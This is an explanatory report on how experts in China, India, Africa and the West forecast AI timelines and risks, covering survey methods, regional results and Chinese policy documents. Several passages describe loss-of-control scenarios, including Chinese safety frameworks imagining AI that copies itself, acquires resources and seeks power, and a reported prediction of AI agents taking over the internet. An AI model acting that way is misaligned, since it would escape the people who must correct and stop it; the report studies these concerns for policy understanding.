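# What Chinese, Indian, African and Western experts expect from AI

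## The four communities and the evidence on what they expect

Researchers, officials and company leaders in China, India, Africa and the West disagree about how soon very capable AI systems will arrive, which harms deserve attention first, who stands to gain, and what it would take to keep such systems under human control. Governments are trying to agree on common rules for AI, but people who expect a catastrophe within a few years want different rules from people who expect to miss out on AI's profits.

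In late 2026, public figures in the United States, China, India and South Africa took different positions on AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, reported his prediction that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Amodei also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The next day President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, complained of "fearmongering".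 A week later sources in India's IT ministry said that India had no reason to pause because it was not working on the most capable systems, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). In November South Africa's deputy president, Paul Mashatile, warned of a different danger, that Africa would remain a consumer of other people's technology, according to Patel's *Africa risks being left behind in AI race, warns Mashatile* (2026).

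### Forecast, worry, priority and policy

These remarks are mostly not rival predictions. Only Amodei put a date on anything, and someone can accept his forecast but reject his policy on chips. Guo was answering a proposal that the United States should hold China back, and he did not deny that AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

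An expectation, strictly speaking, is a forecast, or a belief about what will happen, and a useful forecast comes with a date or a probability. Evidence about worries, priorities and policies bears on expectations only indirectly. Worry is how much people mind a prospect, and they can worry a great deal about an outcome to which they give a one per cent chance. A priority is a place in a ranking, so it depends on what else is competing for money and attention. A policy is what an institution does.

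The best-known document in the debate shows how easily people can confuse what experts expect with what they think should be a priority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it in full. The statement includes no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it in good conscience, because that chance amounts to about eight million expected deaths, while someone who thinks extinction is likely but unavoidable might well refuse.

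India is the opposite case, because officials there worry about AI safety but don't want a pause. The ministry sources told Business Standard's news agency that "of course, we are concerned about safety issues", but they saw no need to pause because the trouble comes from frontier models, which India does not build. India therefore has little to pause, but models built elsewhere can still do harm there. The sources seem to recognize this, since they added that the government was already tightening the rules on reporting AI incidents. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that wider adoption, and coping with its consequences, is the more immediate concern for India. Unnamed officials are weak evidence of what a whole government believes, but their answers show that a government can take a danger seriously and still rank it below growth.

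Such gaps have a general explanation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because their choices also depend on their values, constraints, feasible options and tolerance for risk. Their example is a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation. The same applies to states. A government without a frontier laboratory has none to halt, whatever it believes about the consequences, so its failure to halt one is poor evidence of optimism.

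How much people talk about AI is also a poor guide to what they believe about it. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that 128 delegations mentioned AI at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, and that more leaders spoke about it than about climate change. These counts treat a delegation that hopes for better harvests the same as one that fears extinction.

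### Who the experts are

An expert community consists of the researchers, officials, company leaders and policy analysts who work on AI in a region and influence its decisions about the technology. In the United States, the heads and former employees of a few companies lead much of the debate about frontier AI. The Chinese voices that foreigners hear are ministry spokespeople, company researchers and the academics whom state newspapers choose to quote. Ministers, their officials and policy analysts account for much of the Indian debate. The African debate is largely among policymakers, technology entrepreneurs and development scholars, few of whom have trained a frontier model.

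A survey's entry requirements therefore partly determine its results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Participants needed either two years' professional work on AI risk or three substantial publications, and most had both. These are sensible tests of expertise, but they favour places where universities and foundations pay people to study AI risk. Of the 211 participants with a recorded region, 167 were listed under North America or Europe, 17 under Asia and two under Africa. An official who drafts Kenya's data rules might meet neither requirement, yet may have more influence over how Kenyans live with AI than anyone who qualifies.

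The regional labels are rough. "The West" means the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union, and its researchers are hard to separate from China's. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading research meeting. They found that 57 per cent had taken their first degree in China, and that 69 per cent of this group work there now. Roughly 18 per cent of the whole sample therefore took their first degree in China and work somewhere else. Many of them would count as Chinese in a survey that sorts people by first degree and as American in one that sorts by employer.

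Many researchers who move abroad stay there for years. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 leading researchers with Chinese first degrees who had been at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. In the 2019 data from which the hundred came, 27 per cent of the researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 11 per cent from India. Some researchers who returned to China have become very influential. Yang Zhilin is Chinese by any definition, but he trained partly in the United States. After studying at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI. American start-ups now build products on its models. None of these figures covers officials, who move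 between countries far less, so the overlap is probably much smaller among the people who write national strategies.

The label "African" covers more than fifty states. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke describe several competing ways of talking about AI on the continent, from leapfrogging, the hope of skipping stages of development that rich countries went through, to warnings of a new extraction economy. Some concerns recur across borders. Adegoke (2026), in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa*, reports that the absence of African languages from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, has become a major concern of policymakers and technology leaders. Kihaki, in *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*, describes leaders taking the continent's digital agenda to the United Nations.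 People who share these concerns can still hold quite different beliefs about what AI will do.

The West is also divided. SDGCounting and Kickert note that at the General Assembly, Trump promised to encourage faster development while Spain urged restraint. Americans also disagree among themselves, as Amodei's quarrel with Trump shows. Some Europeans see California as different from the rest of the West. In an interview for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a doctoral student spoke of "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset" about the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace.

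Dissent within India is easy to find. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, called for India to argue for a temporary, verifiable pause at the frontier, a week before the ministry sources saw no need for one. Dissent within China is harder to see from outside, partly because experts' views are reported through state media. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Chinese experts as saying that no winner of an AI race could escape its dangers. The quotations come from the state-run *Global Times*, on the same day as the foreign ministry's rebuke. The experts may well believe this, but their agreement with the ministry in that newspaper is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues do.

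### The terms

Many forecasts are about when AI will match human beings, but definitions of that point vary. In large surveys of researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition, which Sarma and colleagues also give, requires only that machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine that could do most professions competently, including accounting, law and translation, would meet the older definition but not the stricter one if people could still clean hotel rooms for less money.

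Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, but there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI's founding charter defines it by the ability to do "most economically valuable work". Some researchers compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including memory and reasoning, while others care most about whether it can choose and pursue goals without instructions. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists inside the company that built it, when it reaches ordinary users, and when it changes wages or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no great effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The distinction also matters when comparing regions, because an expert in a country that imports its AI may be thinking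 of the day it arrives in local clinics and offices, while an expert in San Francisco is thinking of the day it first works.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend, which raises the question of whose intentions count. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Alignment and control can fail separately. Operators can repair a badly aligned system if they can still switch it off, but a system that nobody can stop is dangerous even if its aims look harmless at the time.

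### Surveys, strategies and foresight exercises

Surveys are the most direct evidence of what individuals believe. Repeating a question a few years later shows whether opinion has changed, and a large sample shows how widely people differ. But Sarma and colleagues list serious weaknesses. Small changes in wording can change the answers substantially, respondents may be unusually optimistic about the field's potential, and no one has a track record of predicting an event without precedent. Small samples also weaken comparisons between regions, since two African participants cannot represent a continent, however carefully the organisers framed the questions.

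A national strategy is a public document that sets out a government's aims for AI, and it is evidence of what the government is willing to say and to fund. The funding is more informative, because a budget for computing centres takes money from something else, whereas any spokesperson can endorse AI "for good and for all", as Guo did in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Ministers also choose their words for an audience. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). These are the developing states of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which have most to fear from such divides. Omissions are even harder to interpret. If a strategy does not mention extinction, its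 drafters may have thought extinction improbable, a matter for the countries that build frontier models, or a bad subject to raise in front of investors.

In a foresight exercise, a group works out several possible futures in order to plan for them. The results are not forecasts, though people often quote them that way. Sarma and colleagues compare the method with defence planning, where planners may disagree about how likely an attack is but prepare for it if it is plausible and the consequences would be grave. A scenario in which AI escapes human control shows that the participants could imagine it and thought it worth preparing for, but not how likely they thought it was. Different participants might also have produced different scenarios. Even one group's advice can depend on its premises. In exercises from 2024 that Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' policy recommendations varied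 dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

These kinds of evidence cover the four communities unevenly. Western researchers are by far the easiest to survey, while evidence about African expectations comes mostly from speeches and strategies. In a direct comparison, Western experts appear to fear extinction and African experts exclusion. That contrast may be partly real, but some of it comes from comparing scientists' anonymous estimates of what will happen with ministers' public accounts of what their countries need.

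## What surveys of AI researchers find by region

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median (middle) estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Those with North American and European degrees gave 5 per cent. The Asian-educated researchers also expected very capable machines sooner. Speeches and national strategies give a different impression, that Western experts fear extinction while experts elsewhere worry about more immediate problems. But small changes in the wording of a survey question affected the answers at least as much as region did. The published results also contain little information about India and almost none about Africa.

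The figures come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the most informative about regions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views about risk had no special reason to reply. Respondents received $50 or the equivalent.

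### How the answers become a date

AI Impacts asks respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, will become feasible, and tells them to ignore adoption. An expert in a country that imports its AI should therefore give the date when HLMI first works in a laboratory, although nobody can check that everyone followed the instruction.

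Each respondent gives three pairs of a date and a probability. In 2023, half of them estimated how many years it would take until HLMI was 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. It starts at zero, climbs, and levels off towards 100 per cent. Two numbers fix it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, and a computer picks the two that bring the curve closest to the three answers. The last step is to average everybody's curves, year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for N people, the group's probability is

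F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the date that newspapers quote is the one at which F(t) reaches 50 per cent.

Averaging researchers' probability curves can give an earlier date than averaging their individual dates. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 10 and 90 per cent within 20, while another gives the same probabilities for 40, 100 and 200 years. Their 50 per cent dates average 55 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50 per cent after only about 25. By then the first researcher is nearly certain that HLMI has arrived, which alone brings the average to almost 50 per cent, so the second has to add only a few percentage points. The resulting date can be one that nobody in the group would have chosen.

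The regional figures are also averages. "Asian respondents expect HLMI in 30 years" means that the average of their probability curves reaches 50 per cent at 30 years. A typical Asian respondent may have given a different figure, and the respondents may have disagreed with one another.

### Researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first survey, which was answered by 352 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, 21 per cent of those contacted in 2016. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 30 years, by 2046. Those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years, by 2090. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents,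 at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

Other differences among the respondents don't seem to explain this. Grace and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question. Respondents with a first degree from North America still predicted nearly three times as many years to HLMI as those with one from Asia, and respondents with a European degree predicted about 1.7 times as many. Seniority and citations made no clear difference.

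Some respondents to the same survey estimated when machines would be able to do particular jobs, and then every job. The table shows how many years after 2016 each group expected the chance of this to reach 50 per cent.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
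| All jobs | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Respondents educated in Asia gave the earliest date in four of the five rows, though on truck driving they were only barely earlier than the North American group. On AI research, the European group's date was 29 years earlier than theirs. Two of the Asian figures also can't both be right, since they put machines able to do every job 104 years away but machines able to do AI research, which is itself a job, 109 years away. Fewer than a hundred people across all regions answered the question about all jobs, so a few odd answers could have produced this inconsistency, which is a reason not to read any one of these figures too closely.

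The last row raises a bigger difficulty. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job as well, so HLMI and the automation of all jobs should arrive at about the same time. Respondents educated in Asia put HLMI 30 years away but the automation of all jobs 104 years away. This 74-year gap between two descriptions of nearly the same event is much larger than the 44-year gap between Asia and North America on HLMI. The mismatch has appeared in every later wave for which AI Impacts has published both dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possibility they mention is that respondents to the jobs question had first considered several specific occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

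In 2023 the whole sample gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures cannot be used to measure how much the gap narrowed. Europeans came in between in 2016, so comparing Asia with everyone else would have given a smaller gap that year. Some narrowing is likely, because the whole sample's estimate fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023, which leaves less room for disagreement.

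The eleven-year difference between regions is also smaller than the effect of how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed dates put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so they cannot have created the difference between regions. But the size of the effect means that neither region's date is a good measure of what its researchers believe. The order of the regions is more trustworthy than the dates, since Asian-educated respondents predicted HLMI significantly earlier than North Americans in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

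By 2023 the rest of the field had moved towards them, and the whole sample's date of 2047 was within a year of the one Asian-educated respondents had given in 2016. None of these dates is a reliable guide to current opinion, because the 2023 respondents answered three years ago and opinion had moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months before that. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That summary does not divide the respondents by region.

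### The chance of extinction

Two kinds of question in the 2023 survey give different impressions of whether Asian researchers are as unworried about the worst outcomes as people often assume.

One question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity. These were the median answers, again by region of first degree:

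| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On this question, researchers educated in Asia seem more optimistic than the other respondents. They gave a higher probability to both kinds of good outcome, a lower probability to a moderately bad one, and the same 5 per cent probability to an extremely bad one.

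For the other kind of question, respondents directly estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10 per cent among those educated in Asia and 5 per cent among those educated in North America or Europe. A reader could therefore conclude that Asian researchers are the most hopeful in the world from the table alone, or the most afraid from the direct question alone.

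It isn't clear how to reconcile the two. Some Asian-educated respondents may have had lasting disempowerment in mind, which only the direct question mentions, and counted it as "on balance bad" in the table, although that should have made their figure for "on balance bad" high and it is the lowest of the three. The difference may also arise because the first question has respondents divide 100 per cent among extinction and four other outcomes, while the second asks for a separate probability. Timing could contribute a little too. One version of the direct question covers only the next 100 years, which gives anyone who expects HLMI early a reason to choose a higher number, but only about a quarter of respondents saw that version.

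The gap between the regional medians of 10 and 5 per cent could also come from only a slight difference in answers. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the direct question, chosen at random. The plain version asked about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". For this version, 47 per cent of people gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and the median was 5 per cent. Another version asked about the same catastrophe arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". For that one, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and the median was 10 per cent, even though the second catastrophe is one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more probable. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when nearly half a group says 10 or more, a rise of four percentage points in that share is enough to double the median.

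How much respondents had thought about the subject mattered about as much as where they had studied. The median answer was 9 per cent among those who had thought about it a lot and 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little.

Asian researchers were more hopeful about AI than other researchers, but their answers to both questions showed no less worry. On one question they gave the worst outcomes the same probability as everyone else, and on the other they gave them a higher probability.

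### Who counts as Asian

In the 2023 timing results, 624 people had first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. "Asia" combines China and India with every other country on the continent. In the 2016 survey, 36 of the 68 Asian-educated respondents to the HLMI question had studied in China and 20 in India. The early dates given by Asian-educated researchers may therefore come mainly from those who studied in China, and 20 people are too few to show whether Indian researchers share them.

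Africa is more poorly represented. In 2016 Grace and colleagues grouped it with the Middle East, South America and Oceania, and the four regions together had 21 respondents. Even if all 72 of the "other" respondents in 2023 had studied in Africa, which they surely had not, they would have made up less than 5 per cent of the sample. We cannot tell from these numbers whether African researchers expect advances in AI to come early or late.

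Sorting people by where they earned their first degree also groups researchers in China with the many Chinese graduates who work abroad. The results may help show how growing up and studying in Asia affects researchers' views, but a government that wants to know what researchers in Chinese laboratories expect needs responses sorted by employer. It would also want to hear from officials and policy analysts, whom AI Impacts does not survey.

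Some groups were also less likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, people who had studied in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond in 2023 as the average invitee. Because those who did respond expected HLMI earlier and gave extinction a higher probability, AI Impacts argues that a survey without this bias would have found AI "sooner and more risky". That follows if the Asian-educated people who didn't respond think like those who did, which is unknown. Payment may have contributed to the gap, because the company that handled the rewards could not pay people in every country, and in some places respondents could choose only a donation to charity. Industry researchers were even more underrepresented, only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Companies build most frontier models in both China and the United States, so the survey has the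 weakest coverage of the people doing the most advanced work.

### The London survey and the quarrel over probabilities

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London think that AI Impacts asks the wrong kind of question. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reports a survey from the summer of 2024 with 4,260 usable responses from people working in 92 countries. Its central question was open-ended, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and it asked for no forecasts. The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent. The team concludes that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it.

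The 3.4 per cent figure is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, whose typical respondent gave extinction or something similar at least a one in twenty chance. The figure counts people whose greatest worry is extinction, while AI Impacts asked how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity may still worry most about fake videos, because those are already here. Respondents could also name only one worry, so the others may consider extinction impossible or rank it second.

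The existential risk category is also narrow. O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately the people who mentioned alignment and control (4.0 per cent), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4 per cent, since one answer could fall into several categories, and about as many people named malicious use. That is still a small minority, but it is larger than the 3 per cent who mentioned existential risk.

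The two surveys had similar results where their questions overlapped. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation was also among the three harms that the London team's respondents chose most often from a list.

The London team objects to asking researchers for probabilities partly because, in its view, AI Impacts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, when they are experts in building AI and have no special skill at forecasting its effects. A single number also hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ, and it leaves no room for anyone who would describe the danger in other terms. The team adds that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. UCL Centre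 for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the value of researchers' views lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how people close to the technology see its risks.

AI Impacts replies that guessing about the future is unavoidable, because a government that regulates a technology or leaves it alone is already guessing how much good and harm it will do. It argues that the open guesses of a few thousand well-informed people are better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. The survey also shows that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny, and this holds even if every probability in the survey is badly off. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so that figure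 cannot have come from campaigners who were eager to take part.

AI Impacts also points out that its response rate was much higher than the London team's. The London paper gives a rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4 per cent of the 99,516 invited, and the team offered no payment. A sample with a low response rate can still be representative, but people interested in the subject can more easily dominate the results, and the London team acknowledges that this probably happened to some extent.

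The London team has a strong case that the forecasts are unreliable. The method puts HLMI 17 or 34 years away depending on how the question is asked, so it does not measure a settled belief, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same, arguing that someone who means "almost no chance" would write 0 or 1 per cent rather than 5. That seems right about answers of 5 per cent, but they could still be either considered judgements or just a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

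The objection that probabilities hide disagreement is weaker, because AI Impacts publishes the spread of answers as well as the middle, and the spread is wide. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and many of them also gave high chances to extremely good ones. Probabilities also have an advantage over a single greatest worry when comparing regions. If 3 per cent of researchers in both China and the United States named extinction as their greatest worry, the Chinese researchers might still think extinction ten times as likely as the Americans do, and answers to the London question would not show the difference.

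The London results contain very little about regions. The team tested whether worries varied with gender, type of employer and several attitudes, such as whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable (51 per cent thought so), but did not test for geography. It did compare researchers in Britain with the rest and found no marked differences on any major issue. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the 3.4 per cent is chiefly a Western figure, even though the respondents came from 92 countries.

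China accounted for 8 per cent of respondents. China and India together supplied roughly 430 of the 714 people in low- and middle-income countries. The other 290 or so were spread over 45 countries, and almost all of any African respondents must be among them. The team ran the survey only in English and invited only people who had written papers in English. This excluded researchers in Dakar who publish only in French, for example, and researchers in Hangzhou who publish only in Chinese. People who read and publish in English meet many of the same arguments about AI wherever they live, so the survey probably makes the regions look more alike than they are.

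### Whether to slow down

Researchers' views on the speed of AI development may have changed since these surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

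The rise from about a third to more than half may not reflect a large change of mind, because the two questions are different. Someone could think somewhat slower progress would be best but oppose any attempt to enforce it, or like the current pace in general but want the few most advanced laboratories to stop.

A majority of all researchers also does not imply a majority in every region. If two-thirds of a sample worked in the West, as in the London survey, 70 per cent support among them and 15 per cent among the rest would produce an overall majority. Anyone using the November result to argue about what China or India would accept needs the figures for that country.

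### Reports of Chinese scepticism

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, conducted in August and September 2025. The interviews were about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and builds better AI, starting a cycle of improvement that no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, participants who knew the Chinese research community said that people there widely doubted an intelligence explosion. This seems at odds with AI Impacts' finding that Asian-educated researchers expect HLMI early.

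Field and colleagues call their international findings speculative, and the evidence they quote is thin, coming from one professor from China. The professor described how people on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, reacted to posts about an intelligence explosion, saying first that they "don't think it's possible" and then that they think it is years ahead, which is a different belief. Most Weibo users are not AI researchers. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in taking over the world. The professor was not a sceptic, and elsewhere in the study predicts that AI companies will try to remove humans from research "by all means".

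Doubts about an intelligence explosion are also common in the West, and participants reported them in Germany and Britain. The sharpest division in the study is between AI companies and universities. People at the companies said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their leaders encouraged it. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". None of the companies that the study counts as frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) is Chinese. So when a professor reports that Chinese people are sceptical and an engineer at an American company reports that colleagues are not, the difference may be due as much to where they work as to which country they know. Interviews inside Chinese AI companies would help to separate the two explanations.

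The interviews and the surveys could both be right, because HLMI and an intelligence explosion are different things. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave a median chance of only 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60 per cent that it would be within thirty. A typical respondent thus expected machines to match people well before far surpassing them. A researcher in Beijing can consistently believe that machines will do all human work by 2040 and that they will improve gradually. That researcher would give AI Impacts an early date but sound sceptical about an intelligence explosion to an interviewer from Berkeley.

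## What Chinese officials, scientists and companies expect

Chinese officials want AI in almost every part of the economy by 2030, and since 2024 they have also written that a future AI system might escape human control. Several of the country's best-known scientists have worried about this for longer, though they disagree about what to do. Company leaders talk mostly about building human-level AI and, increasingly, AI that improves itself, and much less about losing control of it.

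### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council also called for AI to stay safe and controllable, but it gave no date by which machines would be as capable as people.

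They may not even have had such machines in mind. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that readers could safely assume the first meaning in 2017 but no longer can, because the 2026 Five-Year Plan treats the phrase and general-purpose large models as separate lines of work. Officials therefore want researchers to pursue AGI, but that doesn't show whether they expect to achieve it, or how soon.

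The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These figures are ambitions, and officials have considerable freedom to decide what counts as adoption. Still, they suggest the government is confident that AI will be fairly capable within five years, since it would be unlikely to aim for 90 per cent if it thought AI agents would still be unreliable in 2030.

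Western analysts disagree about whether Beijing is also aiming for AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen experts interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), says that Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close, while China's political leaders do not start from the conclusion that it is. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead describes AGI as a goal that the national government shares with Chinese companies and institutes. An article in The Wire China likewise calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on adoption means China does not take AGI seriously. Both sides could be right, because a government can pay for AGI research while basing its economic plans on software that it can already buy.

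### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese regulators were planning for a loss of human control two years before the American warnings of September 2026. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea through successive documents, beginning with a September 2024 safety framework drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with people for control.

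In September 2025 the regulator released an expanded version, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In this version, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The framework also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later described this principle as a guard against dangers to human survival and development.

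The scenario is similar to the one that worries many American researchers, but "cannot rule out" could mean any probability from one in a million to one in three.

Officials have since written more specific rules, mostly about smaller failures. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which suggests the term refers more to errors such as deleting the wrong files than to an agent seizing power. In July Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", which covers both kinds of failure.

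On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This was probably not a response to the American warnings. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, had already told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

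### The reaction to the American warnings

Chinese officials and state newspapers dismissed Dario Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", but they had not objected to earlier American warnings. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said in June and July that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government said nothing.

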